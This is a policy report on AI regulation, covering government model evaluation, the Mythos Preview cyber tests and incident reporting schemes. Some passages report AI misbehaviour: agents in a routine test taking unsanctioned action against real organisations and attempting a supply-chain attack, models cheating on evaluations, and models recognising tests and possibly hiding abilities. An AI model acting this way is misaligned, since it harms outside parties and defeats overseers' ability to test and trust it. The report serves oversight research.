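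The joint essay can't show that skeptics of regulation would accept these measures, because none of them signed it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that regulation necessarily hurts innovation. Their April essay cites a 2000 US law that helped people trust online commerce by making electronic signatures valid. Their support should reassure a legislator who doubts that AI is dangerous more than one who doubts that government is competent.

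### What counts as extraordinary

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* what would follow if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong. He praised their original essay and accepted that the economic evidence so far fitted it. But he doubted that AI would stay normal, and he worried more than they did about its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. He described a plan under which government would stop companies from selling AI products it considered too dangerous.

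Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, listing three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention. It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate but haven't demonstrated. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention needn't have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

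Hiring engineers into government has none of these marks. A statute requiring safety tests before release has the first two, because it binds a developer before anyone has been hurt, but it passes through the legislature. Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary pre-release testing fairly low on the scale, and say it could give defenders time to prepare if governments do it well. They also consider export controls on computer chips modest.

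*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a clear case from a month later. In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, citing national security. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The order was precautionary, it applied to the developer, and the executive imposed it without new legislation, so it had at least two of the marks and arguably all three.

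Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have governments improve defences than restrict AI models. They point to software that finds security flaws automatically, for example by feeding a program random inputs. For years such tools have been better than unaided people at parts of this job, and anyone could download them. Defenders still gained more than attackers, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that 15-year-olds could still take down leading websites in the early days of the internet, and they think government help might have reduced the damage. For AI, they want similar help for the schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies that can't defend themselves. If they are right that restricting a model delays its spread by only a few months, the delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare.

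Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have not paid for resilience because it requires many parts of government to act. Congress must legislate and provide money, agencies must work together, and somebody must warn and help thousands of local organisations. In the United States, decades of added veto points and procedures have made that kind of work very difficult. By contrast, the president alone can restrict AI companies, and a restriction has the moral appeal of putting the burden on the firms that create the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor note that "we are yet to see concrete federal action" even where both camps agree, on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers.

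This explanation is plausible, although they offer little evidence for it beyond the general record. If it is right, an advocate with a list of measures everybody accepts still has most of the work to do. By December 2026, after the midterm elections, Wiblin thought there were signs of large bipartisan majorities for whistleblower protection and incident reporting (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*), though he was less sure of support for these than for tougher export controls.

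The May essay's claim that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies" doesn't fit the April essay. The claim is true of helping a hospital secure its computers, but the April list of resilience measures included transparency requirements and adverse event reporting, and companies would have to pay staff to comply with both. Anyone using this work to defend a policy package should separate the measures that impose costs on companies from those that don't, because a regulation skeptic certainly will.

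### Transparency about what?

The main duties in the joint essay would require developers of the most advanced AI to show how they test, restrain and audit their models. In April, Narayanan and Kapoor were equally interested in what happens once AI is in use, and wanted policies to monitor its uses, risks and failures. The failed sepsis tool shows why disclosures from frontier developers can't replace that monitoring. Its maker, Epic, sells software to hospitals and isn't a frontier developer, so disclosures about the safety of frontier models wouldn't have revealed the tool's flaw. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that wouldn't be available when a warning was needed.

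The two camps disagree even about basic facts of AI use. As evidence that AI is spreading very fast, the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two figures probably measure different things, but the camps draw opposite conclusions from them about how quickly a cautious profession adopts AI. A duty to publish aggregate data on use would help settle such disputes, and either camp could accept it with little risk to its broader views, but the joint essay doesn't ask for one.

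The camps agree most explicitly on disclosing AI's role in AI research, which is also the most difficult disclosure. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) found no systematic reporting from the leading companies on how much of this research AI does, how much computing power it receives or how many improvements began as its ideas. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study based on extensive access to Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

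Because of that redaction, an AI safety advocate can't tell how close the company is to a dangerous acceleration, and a skeptic can't check an impressive claim that, as Salvaggio points out, appeared shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public. A confidential report to a government body such as CAISI might reassure the advocate more than the skeptic. The joint essay calls for information to reach the public but doesn't address what to do when a company claims that publication would reveal trade secrets.

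Narayanan has since gone beyond asking for information and suggested a target for regulation. In a September 2026 note, he credited Anthropic for sharing a chart of how much of its research work AI could handle, but denied that the chart pointed to an intelligence explosion. He argued that handing tasks to AI is a long way from automating the whole process, because people still do the work between tasks. He thinks this human bottleneck keeps people in control. A fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement, could end that control, and he called it "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than computing thresholds. In *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 post in his newsletter, Dean Ball similarly supports laws to keep humans in charge of AI development, but warns against treating every use of AI in AI research as a danger.

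So a leading capability skeptic and an occasional opponent of AI regulation might now both accept a restriction that safety advocates want. But officials couldn't enforce a rule against closed loops without knowing how far a company had automated its research, so a reporting duty would have to come first. It would be useful even if no company ever closed the loop, because the reports would help officials see which claims of acceleration were exaggerated.

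### Research on which risks?

"More research on AI risks" can also mean different things. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities and neglects what happens once AI is in use. They said that very little is known about how criminals and other attackers use AI, and that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, draws its cases from news reports and so includes only what journalists chose to cover.

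The AI Futures Project called the complaint about neglect false. By its count of papers at major conferences, research on matters such as bias and fairness outnumbers research on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. It also compared more than 400 people working on responsible AI at Microsoft with perhaps 125 working on alignment at all companies combined. The 125 figure is a rough estimate based on a 2022 forecast of the field's size and an assumption that a quarter of the field works in companies. The AI Futures Project still found it astonishing that anyone would propose, as a compromise, moving even more money to the larger side.

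Both complaints could be correct. A paper that measures a model's bias on a standard set of questions counts as "normal technology" research in the AI Futures tally, but it does not show how fraudsters use chatbots. Research on misalignment can be scarce while research on actual misuse is scarcer still. A bill that funds research on "AI risk" would leave the two camps to fight later over how to spend the money. Separate budget lines for studying real incidents and for studying advanced models would settle more of that argument in advance.

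Narayanan and Kapoor's own work isn't limited to the downstream side. Their list of publications, *at a glance*, includes studies of how reliable AI agents are and an August 2026 article on whether agents can do open-ended AI research. They have also planned to turn their evaluation project into an early warning system for when agents become capable of large real-world effects. Safety advocates want much the same measurements. The skeptics put more weight on long, messy tasks than on benchmark scores, but testers can use both.

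### Other capability skeptics

Narayanan and Kapoor object to being called skeptics, since their essay compares AI to electricity in its second sentence. They don't speak for everyone who doubts that catastrophic AI is near, and four other prominent doubters have taken quite different positions on policy.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that large language models are unreliable and won't lead to general intelligence. He nevertheless told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that AI needed a dedicated agency and a safety review before wide release, similar to the review of new drugs. He wants strong oversight because companies are deploying systems that don't work properly. His proposal would have the first two marks of an extraordinary intervention.

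Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 and 2024 that governments should regulate AI products and leave research and development alone. He has also been one of the strongest defenders of open models. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, makes nearly the same distinction between applications and the underlying technology. Both would like much of Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group, which safety advocates dislike. They would have more reason to hesitate over a duty that applies to a model before anyone builds a product with it.

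Emily Bender, a linguist, rejects talk of superintelligence as hype that distracts from harm to workers and the public. In March 2023, she and her co-authors on a well-known critique of language models called for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media. They too want transparency, but a report on catastrophic risk would contain almost none of what they asked for.

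Of the five families of measure, transparency therefore seems to attract the widest support in principle, and its content varies most from one supporter to the next. Doubting AI's capabilities tells us little about what someone thinks government should do. Marcus wants more regulation than many safety advocates have asked for, while LeCun and Ng oppose rules at the level of the model. (How such people respond to an actual bill is a different question from what they recommend in general.)

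### Agreeing without agreeing why

Constitutional lawyers call a settlement an "incompletely theorized agreement" when people accept the same practical rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. One example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters came from philosophical and religious traditions that could never have agreed on where rights come from. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who study AI governance, proposed this kind of agreement as a model for cooperation between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute looks intractable.

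In such an agreement, each side wants the whole measure for its own reasons, whereas in the compromise that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, each side gives up part of what it wants. *ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is a small example. Its writer thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong about AI but may be right about policy, because not slowing down defences matters even more if AI is abnormal.

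An agreement of this kind can be too vague to settle anything, for example if the parties agree only that AI development should be responsible. Parts of the joint essay are open to this criticism. It calls for independent audits but doesn't say who chooses the auditors, which companies must admit them, or what happens after a bad result. To write a bill, supporters would have to agree on these details, and on which incidents to report and who may read the reports.

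The agreement can also break when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. Both sides accept in the joint essay that strong AGI in the next decade would make the normal technology view obsolete. Agreement would be harder before then, if the evidence were ambiguous. For example, a government test might suggest that an AI system could do most of a research team's work. The *AI 2027* team might see the start of an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor might see another tool with human bottlenecks. Both would still want the government to have the staff to run such tests, but they would disagree about how it should respond to the result.

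## Building government capacity to evaluate AI models

A government evaluator obtains a model, decides which risks to look for, gives it tasks, tries to get its best performance, and compares the results with what people can do. The testing has to run on computers secure enough to contain the model, and the report has to reach someone who can act on it. The evaluator's choices at each step largely determine whether the work is useful to people who doubt that dangerous AI is coming.

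### From access to report

An evaluator can get access to a model by agreement or by law. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, and UK AISI both rely on voluntary agreements with developers. Agreements are quick to arrange and let engineers on both sides talk freely, but a company can narrow or end them. The EU AI Act instead lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. For the United States, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) propose a weaker legal route in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*: using the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial readiness, to survey the leading developers every quarter. The government would learn what unreleased models can do, but it would have to rely on the companies' own answers.

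Testing before release leaves time to fix flaws and warn defenders, though the company may change the model afterwards. Testing after release needs no permission and examines the product people use, but by then the developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. UK AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Testing a closed model therefore also gives defenders a rough forecast of the capabilities anyone will soon be able to download.

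The next choice is which risks to test. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's new name, directs the center towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A short list suits a small team, and governments have secret knowledge of these subjects that companies lack. UK AISI has a longer list and has also published work on fraud, child abuse imagery, political misinformation and chatbots that flatter their users. The wider range offers more to critics concerned with present harms, but leaves testers less time for each risk.

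The tasks range from exam questions to simulated computer networks. If the evaluator publishes them, outsiders can check their quality, but developers may train on them, deliberately or not. UK AISI keeps its chemistry and biology questions private. NIST launched a general testing programme in July 2026 that also relies on data developers haven't seen, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

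A government can write and run the tests itself or hire a contractor. Contractors can pay market salaries and may already have specialists. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI proposal of the same name, that outside assessors make the most sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle. There are only about five frontier developers, and she thinks government testers could start sooner and work more easily with classified data. They also wouldn't take fees from the companies they assess.

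A model that fails a task may not have had enough time or the right tools. Evaluators usually measure effort in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In one set of cyber tasks, UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. In its network simulations it allows 100 million, and recent models were still improving at that limit. An evaluator needs both limits because the lower one is better for measuring a trend and the higher one is better for estimating what a determined attacker could do.

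A model's score is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Experts averaged 48 per cent on UK AISI's chemistry questions and 38 per cent on its biology questions, so a model scoring 60 per cent would be well ahead of them. For cyber tasks, UK AISI measures difficulty by how long an expert would take. It timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Timing people is slow and expensive, but estimates may be badly wrong, and the longest tasks have the fewest timings.

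Secure computing has become harder as models have learned to act on their own. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target depends on. AISI has since tightened its security. Stricter isolation makes accidents less likely but the test less realistic, because a real attacker would have internet access. Accidents like this should count against government evaluation in any no-regret calculation, since an evaluator can cause harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

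Publishing evaluation results lets buyers, researchers and defenders use them, but confidentiality keeps attack methods and trade secrets from spreading and makes companies more willing to cooperate. An evaluator can publish scores and conclusions while giving the details of each weakness only to the developer and the security services. It still matters who receives those details and what they have to do with them.

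### What the Mythos Preview tests found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published that month, reports how the model did on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level exercises 73 per cent of the time. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level.

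The harder test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack and ran ten attempts. It completed the attack in three of them, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

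If attempts are independent and three in ten succeed, an attacker who can make five has about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Against a real company the attempts probably wouldn't be independent, because the first failure could alert the defenders. The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

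Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. The testers learned little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching that equipment.

UK AISI then received a newer version of the same model. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the change. Two equally capable models, each finishing a little under half the time, would differ by three or more completions in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. But these were also the first completions of Cooling Tower, so the gain is probably real. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so by May the ability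 was no longer limited to one company's models.

The same post compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with a longer trend. In November 2025, UK AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Both models were well above the February trend, but UK AISI didn't claim to know whether they marked the start of a faster one.

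Someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can accept all these findings, since none of them shows an AI system defeating a competent security team. The accompanying advice to install security updates, control access, and keep good logs is also ordinary, and a hospital that follows it will be safer from human hackers too.

### Three evaluators compared

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) put that at about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, with more than three times the staff. Those ratios imply a British budget of between just under $60 million and $80 million. The Commission said in 2025 that the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that figure isn't comparable because the office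 does far more than test models.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $60–80 million, implied by press comparisons | Up to $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget; a tender of about €9 million for outside technical help in 2025 |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small, with no permanent director in November 2026 | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff |
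| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal power to evaluate |
| Power after a bad result | Advice | Advice | Can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Main public output | Model evaluations, research, free testing software | Evaluations of Chinese models, technical guidance | Guidelines and a code of practice for developers |

The EU AI Office has by far the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to test models, so it does not need to employ every specialist itself.

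UK AISI has no regulatory powers but seems to have more influence than its American counterpart. Transformer notes that the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises British organisations on security. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The comparison is imperfect because CAISI may have reported flaws privately, but it is consistent with the difference in resources.

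CAISI's best-known public work compares Chinese models with American ones. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model the agency had seen, but about eight months behind the American leaders, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

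It is less clear what CAISI may still publish. Transformer reported that the administration stopped it from releasing model assessments in June 2026. But the Kimi K3 results came out in July, and NIST has since announced, under the center's new name, guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, so AP's November statement that the center had stopped publishing its research is slightly too strong. The assessments that appeared that summer covered Chinese models, however, and would have been little help to an American hospital or ministry choosing between American products.

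### What the capacity is worth if the danger never comes

A government that buys AI needs to know whether it works. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to help evaluate models during procurement for USAi, the government's shared AI platform. Suppose the government spends $1 billion a year on AI. A $10 million testing office would pay for itself if it made that spending 1 per cent more effective. A $100 million office would need to make it 10 per cent more effective, which is much harder to believe. The smaller office could well be a no-regret policy for its procurement benefits alone, but most of a tenfold expansion would have to be justified as insurance or by other benefits.

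Government evaluators could also check vendors' claims. A company's own tests are likely to show its product at its best, as happened with the sepsis tool. Kapoor gave AP the example of an AI agent that books a flight. The usual test checks only whether the booking is correct, so it would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. A government office could develop a better test once and let every buyer use it. UK AISI already gives away Inspect, its testing software.

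CAISI also works on methods and standards. NIST (2026) reviewed how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment, using three workshops and a literature survey, and found repeated calls for better guidance, including on field studies and incident tracking. Such guidance would be useful to a bank with an unreliable chatbot, even if no model ever helps anyone make a weapon.

Some people who want the United States to lead in AI also support testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that businesses and the armed forces will hesitate to adopt the most powerful models until they are confident that the models are reliable and controllable. Frazier is affiliated with the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, so support for testing extends beyond people who want more regulation. The argument depends on buyers trusting the government's results, and on the office testing reliability as well as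 weapons-related skills.

The main difficulty is that the work with ordinary benefits is often different from the work safety advocates most want. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon requires cleared staff and classified computers, and the results may never reach a procurement officer. Evaluation for procurement therefore needs its own budget line.

### How evaluation fails

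Evaluators have to keep paying for harder tests because models eventually score close to the maximum on existing ones. UK AISI had only six cyber tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a low token cap, so its testers could tell that its abilities exceeded what the tasks could measure, but not by how much. To make its tests harder, UK AISI is now building simulations with active defences. At recent rates of progress, a budget that covers the first set of tasks but not its replacement pays for about a year or two of useful measurement.

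A model can also cheat, for example by finding the answer key instead of solving the problem. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. Testers find it by reading a step-by-step record of the model's actions, which takes far longer than looking at the score.

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, or hide an ability. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it was probably being tested. In an experiment that UK AISI published in April 2026, an agent inside a closed test environment worked out the name of the organisation running it. Warning signs include comments like Claude's, behaviour that changes when the test becomes more realistic, and problems after release that testing hadn't revealed. If a model does something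 dangerous in a test, it has shown that it can, but a clean result deserves less confidence because the model may only have recognised the test.

Dependence on developers' goodwill is harder to see from outside. If Anthropic hadn't supplied the newer version of Mythos Preview, UK AISI's May results would have shown no model completing Cooling Tower. Signs of this dependence are shorter testing periods, missing versions and conditions on what the evaluator may publish. In May 2026, according to Transformer, the Department of Commerce removed a web page describing CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why. An evaluator that will need a company's permission again also has a reason to be lenient. Khan accepts that government testers will need help from industry, which has much of the expertise, but wants the public body to publish its methods and keep the final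 say over them.

Political pressure can do similar damage. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment in April 2026, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. In November, two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both could happen, and a center with more influence but less independence would be less useful to a buyer who wants an honest test.

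Good findings can also go unused because nobody has to act on them. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June, and its director had reportedly been briefed on what they could do. Yet Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among the president's advisers in which CAISI played only a marginal role. A telltale sign of this problem is a decision that doesn't cite the evidence. One modest remedy is to require a named official to reply in writing to each serious finding, even if only to say that no action is needed.

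### Proposals to put CAISI into law

CAISI exists at the discretion of the executive branch. The Secretary of Commerce created it in June 2025 by reorganising the US AI Safety Institute, and a later secretary could reorganise it again. A year after CAISI's creation, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish it in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Congress would still have to appropriate the money before the center could spend it.

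Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He proposed amendments to provide $100 million and remove a limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, agreed that the sum should rise. The unanimous vote shows that members of both parties would accept a small, permanent testing office, but not that they would accept a large one.

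The Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte released the same month with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is more contentious. It would put both CAISI and NAIRR into law, add safety provisions for the most advanced models and override many state AI laws. Khan estimates that it implies about $100 million a year in funding for CAISI. She expects expert salaries and classified computing to strain that budget most, since running a finished model is fairly cheap. Combining these measures could attract companies that want one national rule, but it also gives defenders of state laws a reason to vote against a testing office they might otherwise support.

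OpenAI's proposal, also from June 2026, would go further than making CAISI permanent, the basic step in both bills. Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before they could be released. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would decide what to do, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

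Khan objects mainly to the deadline, because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose CAISI has one team that needs six weeks per model, and five companies submit models at the start of a 13-week period. The team could test two before a deadline at the end of the period, and the other three companies could then release theirs untested. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI's rule does protect companies from delays caused by a slow agency, which regulation skeptics have good reason to worry about. A short extension that CAISI could use only once per model would address part of each concern.

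She also warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal tests that would replace them are ready, there could be several years with neither. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, but some of those tests don't exist yet. For example, there is no agreed way to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's competing proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests. This would restrict developers as well as build government capacity, so people who support funding CAISI don't necessarily support it.

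None of these proposals had become law by the November elections, which gave Democrats control of Congress while a Republican remained president. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in rules for advanced models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Obernolte's bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take office in January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce it.

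## Setting up AI incident reporting

Evaluators can test a model only for dangers somebody has thought of. Officials can learn about failures nobody predicted from incident reports, which can come from hospitals and offices as well as laboratories. The form can be very short. California's covers the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the company was using the model internally. How much officials learn from the reports depends on choices legislators make long before the first one arrives.

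*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine reporting schemes in safety-critical industries. It counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, along with those that did. Most AI laws so far define incidents more narrowly.

### What counts, and who must report

A law can define an incident by its result, such as a death, by the type of event, such as a model entering a computer system without permission, or by what the event implies about future danger. Results are the easiest to verify, but a death is usually public knowledge before anyone reports it. Implications give earlier warning, but someone has to judge them, often before the facts are known. Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this is backwards, because the report is supposed to provide the facts needed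 for that judgement. They want companies to report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks.

That standard also requires judgement. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, mostly avoids this problem in the amendments to California's law that it recommends alongside its paper *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026). The amendments list events a company can observe, such as a model getting round its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, or the theft of an unreleased model. A company would have to report each of these events, even if nobody was hurt. A catch-all would cover near misses and anything else the developer considers important to public safety.

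Current laws require frontier developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 defines these developers by the computing power they use in training, and it covers only incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold, like the one in SB 1047, could soon be obsolete, so LawAI proposes that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training.

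A reporting duty that covers only frontier developers leaves out the company that sold hospitals the failed sepsis tool, and the hospitals that used it. Critics concerned with present harms would want both to report. Victims are another useful source, since they may notice an attack before the developer does. SB 53 lets any member of the public file a report, but the state doesn't have to review reports unless they come from developers.

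### Recipient, deadline and confidentiality

Under SB 53, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. In the EU, they go to the AI Office, which has technical staff and can fine the company. An agency with more authority can do more with a report, though companies may tell it less. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of the scheme and gets little of the benefit. They expect the federal government to be the main actor when national security is involved.

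Companies reasonably object to sending similar forms to several governments. SB 53 sensibly lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own. But as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) pointed out in September, no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, so Cal OES can't use this provision yet.

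A short reporting deadline can take engineers away from containing the problem. One solution is to ask for a brief notice within a day or two and a full account once the incident is over. Less urgent events can go into a periodic report. If the deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, a company that monitors its systems badly gets more time than one that monitors them well. LawAI would therefore add a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures.

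SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law but allows officials to pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It doesn't authorise officials to warn other developers whose systems may have the same flaw. For a capability skeptic, such warnings may be the most valuable part of a reporting scheme, because they prevent ordinary security failures.

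The agency that receives incident reports also needs the authority to follow up on them. SB 53 does not authorise Cal OES to demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation. LawAI would let it compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and require companies to preserve evidence for five years. Regulation skeptics are likely to resist such powers, but a legislature could limit the dispute by allowing an investigation only after a reportable incident, and only into that incident.

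### What the press misses

Collections based on news reports, such as the AI Incident Database, have the selection bias that Narayanan and Kapoor complained about. They are more likely to include a swarm of agents breaking into a well-known company than a chatbot telling a thousand customers the wrong refund policy. A rising count in such a database may also show only that editors have become more interested in AI.

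A legal duty to report can make companies disclose incidents they would rather keep quiet. For years, organisations had no general duty to report cyberattacks, except for breaches of personal data. LawAI notes that most kept quiet about ransomware and espionage for fear of lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputations, so insurers struggled to estimate the cost of cyber risk. More accurate insurance pricing is a benefit of reporting even if no catastrophe ever happens.

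Mandatory reports are also biased, because companies report little beyond what the definition covers. Collections of press reports are still useful as a check, since an incident that is in the newspapers but not in the official register shows a gap in the definition or in compliance.

### Near misses and immunity

Aviation has the best-known scheme for learning from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

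The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its staff remove names before sharing what they learn. The FAA also agreed to waive penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, though the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

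The United crew had nearly all the information that could have saved the TWA flight, although nobody on their own aircraft was hurt. An AI law that requires reports only after someone is injured would miss similar warnings. Aviation's experience also suggests that immunity works best when it is narrow and reports go to someone other than the enforcer. Voluntary reports can't show how often near misses happen, since a rise may mean only that pilots are more willing to file them.

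Copying the scheme for AI would be harder. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only about five frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide which company filed it. Companies also fear alarming investors, and a regulator's waiver of fines wouldn't prevent that. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026.

The EU gives modest protection to companies that report AI incidents. Under its Code of Practice, which developers can choose to follow to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. In LawAI's analysis of the EU rules, Maarten Herbosch suggests that the AI Office go further and promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

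### The clauses side by side

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the California law. According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable incident in identical terms. The table lists New York's deadline and oversight office as Governor Kathy Hochul announced them when she signed the bill in December 2025.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice |
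|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Critical safety incident", in four categories | Same as California | "Serious incident": death or serious harm to health, to property or to the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The Act's list, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
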